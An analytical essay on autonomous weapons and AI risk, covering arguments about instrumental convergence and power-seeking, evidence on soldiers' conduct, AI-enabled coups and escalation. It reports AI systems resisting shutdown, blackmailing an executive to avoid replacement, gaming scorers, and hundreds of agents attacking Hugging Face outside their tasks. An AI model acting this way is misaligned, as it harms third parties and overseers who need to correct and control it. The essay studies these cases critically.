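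## Whether machines would want to kill

Estimates of how many people drones could kill assume that somebody decides to use them for killing, whereas in films the machines decide for themselves. Few researchers think machines have an evolved urge to kill, but a machine without one could still harm people because they stand in the way of its task. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked an outside company for roughly this reason. Most of today's weapons are too simple to do anything similar, but the systems that could one day direct them may not be.

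In this debate, a system's "goal" usually means the outcome that its actions tend to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense.

### The argument from natural selection

Zador and LeCun made the best-known case against worrying about hostile machines in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but that it doesn't supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favored those that survived and reproduced. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals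 people set for it.

Zador and LeCun support this by pointing to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The males presumably aren't much smarter than the females, so intelligence is a poor explanation for the fighting. They think testosterone is a better one. This is reasonable evidence that an intelligent being needn't want to dominate others, but weaker evidence that it needn't want to survive, since female elephants avoid danger too.

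The people most worried about AI accept much of this argument. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant AI might have no goal except making paperclips. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom uses the thesis to warn against assuming that machines have human motives, which is also Zador and LeCun's point. But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion about safety because, under his thesis, intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a desire to dominate.

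The argument is weakest where it moves from "no survival instinct" to "whatever goals we set." This step assumes that people can give a machine the goals they intend, which is one of the main points in dispute. Machines could also acquire human habits without natural selection. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people with evolved drives, and they could imitate some of the behavior in it.

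Zador and LeCun also concede that AI "almost certainly will" be weaponized, and that at worst "World War III might be fought by armies of superintelligent robots". They expect these robots to remain under human command, so people would have only themselves to blame. But they give no reason to think that such a war would be survivable.

They respond to the fact that people choose a machine's goals by mentioning Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human. An autonomous weapon that attacks people breaks this law whenever it works as intended.

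### How harm could follow without hostility

The main reply to Zador and LeCun doesn't dispute their account of evolution. It says that a machine could arrive at something like a survival instinct by planning:

1. A system acts to bring about some outcome.
2. It is usually more likely to succeed if it keeps running and has more resources.
3. If it can work this out, and nothing else in its goal counts against it, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off and to take resources they need.
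4. People can get hurt as a result, even though the system has no goal of hurting anyone.

Staying in operation and gaining resources are both instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares them to stopping for fuel, which almost all drivers need to do at some point, wherever they are going. The supplement describes the danger as "not malice, but indifference".

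Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun in 2019 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch raises the robot's expected score from 0.99 points to 1, so a perfect planner would disable it even for this small gain.

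In this example, the designers can fix the problem by deducting more than 0.01 points if the robot disables its switch. LeCun replied along these lines. He said the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If the machine still misbehaved unexpectedly, people could add new terms to its goal.

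Russell argues more generally that a system can do harm through things its designers leave out of its goal. A system may have to choose values for a hundred variables while its goal depends on only ten. It will often push some of the other ninety to extremes, because doing so helps a little with the ten and doesn't otherwise affect its goal. If people care about one of those ninety, the result could be terrible. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from Russell in which researchers ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumors, because this is the quickest way to run the trials.

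Designers have already run into harmless versions of this problem. Thorstad describes a system that researchers rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the plants, and it stopped watering them. Another system learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

LeCun is probably right that nobody would knowingly give a powerful machine Russell's cancer goal. But the tomato researchers weren't foolish either. They left out something that seemed too obvious to mention, and they could correct the mistake because the system was weak and the plants were simulated.

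### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Russell's examples depend on particular goals, so a skeptic could say he chose bad ones. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what happens across all possible goals. They mention Zador and LeCun among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people, and set out to show that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the environment instead.

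Suppose that a system has only one possible outcome if people switch it off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, each is equally likely to be the one it likes best. Three of the four require staying on, so it would prefer to stay on three times in four.

Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, the system does best if people switch it off, and in the other 18 it does best by staying on. If a running system could reach 999 outcomes and a system that is off only one, random preferences would favor staying on 999 times in 1,000.

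Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well a system could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If the values of outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1, a system with only one available outcome gets 1/2 on average, while a system that can pick the better of two gets 2/3 and so has more power in this sense.

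Their theorem compares each possible goal with the goals you get by rearranging its values among the outcomes. If, after the outcomes are relabeled, one action leads to everything another leads to and more, at least as many of these goals favor the first action as favor the second. When people can shut a system down permanently, shutdown usually leaves it the fewest options.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on a single final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore better for achieving most possible goals, even though very few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

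The proof covers only perfect players in simplified environments with a limited number of situations. The shutdown result also assumes that the system cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Real trained systems are almost never perfect players, and some care mainly about the next few minutes, if they plan at all. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such systems would also gather resources at other agents' expense. They say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense would take power from others.

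Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Training usually leaves several possible goals that fit everything a system has done so far, and they argue that a system with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* says that nobody knows whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as something to avoid, and that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't generally try to maximize the reward used to train them.

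### Gallow's objection

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but still doubts that it would seek survival or resources. He also assumes that the AI is perfectly rational, so his disagreement with Turner and colleagues isn't about how well real systems plan.

He distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

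He then proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favor the first as the second. This is consistent with the three-in-four result. In the example with four outcomes, being off is better than any given alternative half the time, but staying on has the advantage because any of three outcomes could turn out better than being off.

This advantage also depends on the system's control over the outcome. Suppose the system stays on but can't choose among the three outcomes, and each is equally likely. The expected value of staying on is then the average of three random values instead of the highest. If high and low values are equally likely, that average is greater than the value of being off only half the time, so the advantage disappears.

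Gallow finds that a rational AI with random desires does lean toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires, and toward actions that give it more choices later. These tendencies can conflict. A very unusual AI might disrupt the world in ways it couldn't predict, so continuing to run might leave more to chance than shutting down. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which tendency would win in a particular case.

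His objection is strongest against the claim that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence. It is weaker against the example of the coffee robot, which has a known goal and a predictable way to protect it. His finding that a rational AI leans toward keeping its desires also creates a problem for LeCun, who relied on people correcting a machine's goal after it misbehaved, because the machine might resist.

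Philosophers also dispute this tendency. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

### Trained systems don't have random preferences

A more practical objection is that nobody builds an AI by picking its preferences at random. Companies train their systems to do particular things, and discard many that behave badly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

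Thorstad illustrates the objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favor a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, counting the goals that favor staying switched on doesn't show how likely training is to produce them.

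A deliberate preference can easily outweigh random ones in the example with four outcomes. Suppose the values are still random numbers between 0 and 1, but designers add 0.5 to the value of being off. The chance that the system does best by staying on falls from 75% to about 27%. If they add 1, it falls to zero. But if a running system has 999 possible outcomes, adding 0.5 still leaves a chance of about 50%, because at least one of those outcomes almost always has a value close to 1. Training therefore matters a great deal, but an AI with more options needs a stronger preference for being off.

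Thorstad also questions whether the number of options matters at all. He imagines replacing the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states in which an AI could count sheep in various ways but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favors entering it. A sensible AI would presumably see that these states are much the same and ignore how many there are. Thorstad argues that, if so, we can't infer much from "off" being only one state either. This is a good argument against relying on the count by itself, but it doesn't help with a system such as the coffee robot, which would avoid Dreamland because there is no coffee there.

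Thorstad's most important point may be about how far AI systems would go to gain power. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. To argue from instrumental goals to extinction, one has to show that AI systems would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem shows this.

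He is less convincing when he offers reasons for optimism. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes such answers as evidence that capable systems won't misunderstand their instructions as badly as Russell's imaginary one. That may be right, but a system can describe the correct behavior in a conversation and do something else when it has a difficult task to finish.

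### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had begun to test this kind of behavior. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In their version of the test, the interference disappeared once the instructions clearly stated that shutdown took priority. An attempt to finish the problems explains this result better than fear of death does.

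The same year, Anthropic tested models from several companies by having them handle email at a fictional firm. Many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was planning to replace them. The scenario gave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the test shows that they could resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened in the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, which were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident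 from OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, so they tried to find out how the automated scorer worked. METR concluded that this seemed to be the main motive for the attack. Before METR's findings came out, OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

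On either account, nothing suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face or wanted to rule anyone. They launched a serious attack on the company because it seemed to have information that would help them pass a test. This is the clearest real case so far of harm without malice, and it follows the argument from instrumental goals quite closely.

Other details fit the theory less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments because the results would help the group. Neither a simple survival instinct nor a goal limited to each agent's own score would produce this behavior.

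Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, which weakens Thorstad's inference from what a model says about right and wrong. Another agent judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong. Training evidently gave at least one agent a reason to hold back, but it didn't do so reliably.

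Conclusions about the motive call for caution. METR sorted through more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behavior. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. A reader on LessWrong criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms.

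Anthropic has reported incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents and find out how training produced the "motives" behind them. This suggests that developers don't yet know how these motives arose.

None of these incidents involved nearly as much power-seeking as Thorstad says the argument for extinction requires. Nobody reported that the agents tried to injure people or take control of a government, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended. But after July 2026, it would be hard to argue that AI systems cause serious harm only when someone tells them to.

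### What this means for weapons

Instrumental goals can affect what an AI system does only if the system can predict that a shutdown would stop it from succeeding, can take some action to prevent the shutdown, and can plan far enough ahead to connect the two. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could do much more than this. A naval gun in automatic mode meets none of these conditions, and its software has no representation of the sailor who might turn it off.

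Survival makes even less sense as a goal for most attack drones. A Shahed completes its task by blowing itself up. If its software somehow gave it the goal of surviving, it would fly until it ran out of fuel, and its designers would quickly notice the fault.

Narrow systems can still kill people by accident, for the reason Russell gives. A program that learns to recognize armored vehicles may give no weight to a bus next to one, and its lack of a killer instinct won't protect the passengers. This danger comes from recognition errors and from what the designers left out. It grows with the number of weapons that run the same software, even if none of them is clever enough to resist anyone.

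Militaries might also avoid the problem of instrumental goals by keeping their systems narrow. *Comprehensive AI Services*, a model of the future by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each with a limited job. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that under this model, even very capable AI needn't seek power by default, but warns that there may be pressures toward systems with broader goals. War could add to these pressures, since a force that loses contact with its commanders may do better if its machines can make their own plans.

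A story about such a machine spread widely in 2023. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed its operator's approval. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to contact it. Many news outlets reported this as a real test. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment.

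The story is therefore no evidence about existing weapons, but it illustrates well why adding one penalty at a time might fail, since each new penalty leaves the next harmful shortcut open. To carry out the plan in the story, a drone would need to understand that its orders came from a particular person or tower, which is far more than the drones in Ukraine need to understand to follow a truck.

A system that plans a whole operation, like the one Horowitz imagined in 2016, might well understand this. It would know about its commanders, its communications and the enemy's attempts to disable both, and staying in operation would be part of its job. The AI agents that companies now use for programming and research are a better guide to its behavior than today's drones. Judging by those agents, it might usually do what its commanders intended, but sometimes pursue its objective by means they had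 not considered. Nobody has published evidence of how such a system behaves when it controls real weapons.

A machine with none of these problems could still be extremely dangerous. If Zador and LeCun are right that an intelligent machine can pursue whatever goals people set for it, it could carry out an order to destroy a town as readily as an order to fetch coffee.

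## What soldiers' instincts do in war and what machines without them would do

Soldiers sometimes refuse to massacre civilians, and sometimes they murder civilians without orders. A machine with no feelings would not refuse out of pity or murder out of rage. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on who gives the orders. An army that tries to obey the laws of war might harm fewer civilians if its machines were accurate enough. But a ruler who wanted to kill his own people would no longer have to find thousands of soldiers willing to do it.

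### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

The best-known evidence on how soldiers regard civilians comes from a survey by a US Army medical team in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The general commanding the coalition forces requested the survey, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

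About 10% said they had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third approved of torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), quotes these findings and the ones in the table.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
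| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

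*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat different figures for the soldiers. It found that 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%. The difference may come from how each source counted people who skipped the question. The paper also separates the kinds of mistreatment: 13% of soldiers had needlessly damaged property, and 6% had hit or kicked a civilian.

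An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them", and credited their leaders and training. That may be true of torture, but her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating civilians or their property. The real share could be higher, since some people will hide what they did even in an anonymous survey.

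Stress and anger made misconduct more likely. Soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem were twice as likely as others to hit or kick a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Warner and colleagues later studied one brigade in more detail and found that heavy combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Once they took combat into account, post-traumatic stress disorder made no significant difference.

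### Arkin's case for better-behaved machines

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the laws of war in the horror of battle, even with training. He is convinced that machines could do better than people, though he doesn't think they would be perfect.

He gives six reasons. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of the target. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from many sources faster than a person. It would feel no anger or fear. It also needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people tend to. A machine working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might make them behave better.

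Arkin's example of ignored evidence is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought a fighter was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing. A machine acting on that data might not have fired. But machines misread data too. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the jet.

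kbog makes a similar argument in *On AI weapons*, which says that designers could build machines free of anger, libido, egotism and fatigue. kbog expects such machines to behave a little more ethically than soldiers, mainly because a government could set one standard for all of them. However, this also removes the variety among soldiers. In the Army's survey, 17% would have treated every civilian as an insurgent and the others would not. If a commander gave that rule to a fleet of machines, all of them would follow it.

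In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen develops the point about self-protection. Frightened soldiers may shoot a civilian who carries a gun for protection. Because losing a robot costs only money, a machine could take the risk of waiting, and might even be able to destroy the gun and spare its owner. Riesen concedes that this argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones. Their pilots are already safe, so autonomy adds little here. Removing fear also doesn't help when the killing is deliberate, as it was when Russian drone pilots hunted civilians in Kherson.

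The survey is good evidence that soldiers often behave badly, but it can't show that machines would behave better. Arkin had tested a prototype only in simulation when he wrote *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He thought machines could eventually outperform people in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He had wars between states in mind, not counterinsurgencies, where fighters hide among civilians. His evidence about soldiers, however, came from a counterinsurgency, the kind of war he thought machines couldn't yet handle. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

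Soldiers' conduct may be easier to improve than Arkin assumed. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in Iraq showed their troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers on screen should have done. The session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

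Some of this improvement may not be real. The surveys had no comparison group without the training, they came at different stages of the deployment, and the soldiers' commanders had recently told them the right answers. Even so, a fall of nearly two-thirds after one short session is a reason to doubt that misconduct is simply human nature.

### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

A machine would also lack any reluctance to kill. The usual evidence that soldiers have this reluctance comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed in 1947 that only 15 to 25% of riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle, even when they had targets. Marshall thought that many men had a resistance to killing that they didn't know about until they had to kill. Because of his claim, the Army changed its training to make firing more automatic.

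Arkin repeats the 15% figure as fact and says it comes from interviews with 400 men. But Marshall claimed to have interviewed about 400 companies, which would mean tens of thousands of men.

The figure is probably not based on data. In 1988, the military historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving field notebooks contained no sign of such statistics. John Westover, an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews, couldn't remember him ever asking the men whether they had fired. Spiller also thought there hadn't been enough time for so many interviews. He concluded that the systematic research behind the figure appeared to be an invention.

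Later work on other armies doesn't support the figure either. The historian Robert Engen studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled out during the same war and found that the officers worried more about men firing too much than too little. Arkin mentions that half of the F-86 pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns, but this is weak evidence of reluctance because a pilot may never get close enough to an enemy to shoot.

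There is better evidence that killing harms the people who do it. Shira Maguen and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among nearly 2,800 American soldiers back from Iraq, those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for how much combat they had seen. The sociologist Randall Collins argues that most people find violence difficult at close range, more because of tension and fear than compassion. If he's right, a soldier who orders a strike from far away should find killing much easier than one who has to use a bayonet.

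Fear and exhaustion may save more lives in war than pity does. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Antonio Salinas (2024) draws on his experience as an officer in Afghanistan. Soldiers freeze, attacks stall when men start dying, and units usually retreat or surrender long before they have lost the ability to fight. Machines would keep fighting until their programming stopped them or none were left. Salinas thinks fighting to the last machine would become normal, although it has always been rare for soldiers to fight to the last man.

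He is probably right that battles between machines would destroy a larger share of the forces involved. But this would mostly mean more wrecked machines. It would endanger people if one side still had human soldiers, or if the machines couldn't recognize an attempt to surrender.

### When soldiers refused, and when they didn't

Soldiers' reluctance to kill matters most when their government orders them to attack its own people. During the Russian Revolution, on 26 February 1917 by the calendar Russia then used, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment in Petrograd fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. They talked about it overnight, and the next morning they mutinied. Most of the city's garrison soon joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week.

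Refusals have also stopped attempts to seize power. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take control, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

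Other refusals did not prevent killings. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused in May 1989 to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, other officers took the army into the city, and the soldiers killed at least several hundred people. Sudan had both outcomes within two months in 2019. In April, soldiers protected demonstrators outside the army's headquarters, and the generals removed President Omar al-Bashir. In June, paramilitary forces attacked the same camp and killed more than a hundred people.

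Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared over 300 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that the campaigns succeeded much more often when security forces changed sides. The defections may not have caused the success, since soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be losing. But in Moscow and Seoul, the troops had the chance to act before the outcome was decided.

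In these cases, one person's refusal was rarely enough. Refusal worked when it spread through a unit or when the government had nobody else to send. Rulers know this, so they often keep better-paid special forces or recruit from a group that would suffer if the government fell. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad relied on units led by members of his own religious minority. Many other soldiers deserted after 2011, but he stayed in power until December 2024.

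### Power without many followers

Obedient machines would give a ruler a force that never deserts, without having to buy its loyalty. The LessWrong post *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion of a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, argues that even a dictator as persuasive as Hitler had to convince people to follow him, but a tyrant with enough drones could skip this step. It adds that a soldier takes 18 years to grow up, while a factory can make machines much faster. Salinas likewise expects that such regimes would no longer have to worry about troops hesitating in front of a crowd.

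A coup would also become easier to keep secret. Suppose each person a plotter recruits has a 5% chance of warning the government. If he needs 100 people, the chance that nobody talks is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If he needs only ten, it is about 60%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real conspirators choose people they trust and one person's decision affects the others. But needing fewer people could still make a coup much more likely to get started.

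Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument more broadly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI that replaces officials and engineers as well as soldiers, because a leader could then do with almost no human cooperation. They also consider that somebody might secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that an entire military later uses. The weapons might then appear to serve the state until the coup.

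kbog doubts that the effect would be so simple, and points out that automation also shrinks the army. The crew of a conventional gun can leave it and guard the palace gates, but an automatic air-defense gun can't do anything about a crowd. Armored vehicles have also tended to make the population more hostile in past counterinsurgencies, and robots might do the same. kbog sees only weak reasons to expect that autonomous weapons would make governments harder to overthrow, but still regards extreme autocracy as a serious, if unlikely, danger.

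Some weapons, such as the air-defense gun, are useless against a crowd, but a government could buy machines designed for use against one. Small armed drones that can recognize faces would suit a secret police force much better than they suit an army.

### Could such a regime last forever?

A dictatorship that left people alive would destroy humanity's prospects only if it controlled more or less the whole world and never fell. Lasting for decades isn't enough. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 without autonomous weapons, and most of the world has carried on regardless.

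Dictatorships usually end through a revolt, a coup, a defeat in war or a struggle after the leader's death. Autonomous weapons would help a ruler most against revolts. They might also protect him from his generals, who would have fewer soldiers to lead, but whoever controlled the software could then take over quickly. They would help against foreign enemies only as long as those enemies didn't have better weapons.

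Weapons can't solve the problem of succession. In a 2008 essay on the totalitarian threat, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the Soviet Union and China became milder largely because new leaders didn't share their predecessors' aims. He thought that better technology for choosing and controlling successors could make such regimes last much longer, and that a world government would be especially dangerous because it would have no foreign rivals to make it look bad.

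Autonomous weapons could contribute to permanent tyranny, but they couldn't produce it alone. A regime would also need nearly complete surveillance, no outside rivals, and some way to keep the same aims from one leader to the next. Advanced AI might provide all of this, but then the main danger would be AI in general, with the weapons as one part of it.

### How much human reluctance really protects people

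One objection is that murderous governments have seldom had trouble finding people to do the killing. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his roughly 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, and that the older men could be excused if they didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward to be excused at first. Others avoided the shooting later that day, but the battalion killed some 1,500 people. Christopher Browning, the historian who reconstructed the massacre, estimated that at least 80% of the men ordered to shoot kept shooting until the end.

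The men had not been fanatics, and many of them were sick or drank heavily afterwards. Nazi leaders introduced gas vans partly because they noticed the strain that such shootings put on the killers. Reluctance made the genocide harder to organize but didn't prevent it. The organizers of the Rwandan genocide also found huge numbers of willing killers.

Machines would mostly remove the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. A commenter on *Near-Term Risk* notes that a drone won't torture anyone out of boredom, commit rape or cut off ears as trophies. kbog adds that a government could make machines follow the law where policemen might break it out of ethnic hatred, and expects states with such weapons to murder slightly fewer people overall. This is plausible for governments that don't want their forces to commit massacres, but governments ordered the largest massacres as policy,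 and replacing soldiers with machines would not prevent those.

Such drones would still need people to build and maintain them. One commenter in the same discussion objected that this takes the labor of thousands, and another replied that hobbyists had already built automatic paintball guns on small budgets. Workers could strike or sabotage the machines, and a few programmers might be able to disable a whole fleet, something no private could do to an infantry regiment. But a technician in a distant factory doesn't see the crowd and may not know what the government plans to do with the drones. A regime could also pay and watch a few hundred programmers far more easily than an army.

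Rebels could use machines too. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups attacked the army with converted commercial drones, sometimes very effectively. The army then bought drones and jammers in larger numbers and recovered much of its advantage. A government normally has more money than its opponents and can control imports, so it has the advantage in an arms race unless the rebels have a foreign sponsor. An unarmed crowd is in a worse position because it has always relied on soldiers' unwillingness to shoot.

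The most attractive solution would be a machine that refuses unlawful orders. kbog would support a rule that autonomous weapons must never target the country's own people. Arkin's research has a similar aim, a robot that checks each attack against the laws of war before it fires, although he notes that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order. To follow kbog's rule, a drone would have to distinguish citizens from other people, and a ruler might label citizens terrorists or foreign fighters to get around it.

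Even a machine that recognized an unlawful order would protect people only if the ruler couldn't reprogram it. A legislature could require several independent bodies to approve any change to the software, and courts could inspect the machines' records of their orders. Those safeguards might work well in a democracy with strong institutions, but a dictator could dismiss the independent bodies and change the software himself.

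## Whether autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

Autonomous weapons could make it easier for a country to choose war, because fewer of its own soldiers would die. If either side had nuclear weapons, a small war that began this way could become a very large one, and countermeasures against drones would then do little to limit the deaths.

Some evidence supports each step in this sequence, but the whole sequence has never happened. Automated defenses have killed people by mistake, warning systems have reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, and language models often threaten nuclear strikes in simulated crises. In the real cases, people had time to prevent escalation and chose to do so.

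### Would fewer military deaths mean more wars?

Democracies sometimes give up a military operation because their soldiers are dying. After 18 American soldiers were killed in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that US forces would leave Somalia. An operation can also be easier to continue when few soldiers are at risk. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that it could keep bombing Libya without a vote, partly because American forces were in little danger.

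But fear of casualties often fails to stop a war. Russia has continued fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. kbog's *On AI weapons* points out that this fear did little to prevent the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and mainly hampered the long occupations that followed. It also finds it odd that people make this argument against robots but not against body armor, which saves soldiers' lives too. The comparison is partly fair, but body armor saves only some soldiers, while full automation could cut an attacker's military deaths to nearly zero.

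Machines can also make it easier to avoid a war. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes and then canceled them. He said a pilot on board would have made a big difference.

kbog estimates how many extra wars it would take to cancel out the lives that automation saves. Suppose half the people killed in wars are civilians, and machines replace every soldier. Each war then kills half as many people, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than twice as frequent. If 75% of the dead are civilians, each war still kills three-quarters as many people as before. Since 1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.33, total deaths rise if the number of wars grows by more than a third.

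| Civilian share of deaths | Deaths per war after full automation | Increase in wars that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% of the earlier number | 300% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 11% |

kbog thinks that even an increase of a third is unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that both sides replace all their soldiers. In the Iraq War, by kbog's figures, about 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians died. If the coalition alone had replaced its soldiers with machines, total deaths would have been 3.4% lower, and a rise of less than 4% in the number of such wars would have offset that reduction. Wars between a rich country and a poor one are also the ones that robots would make most tempting.

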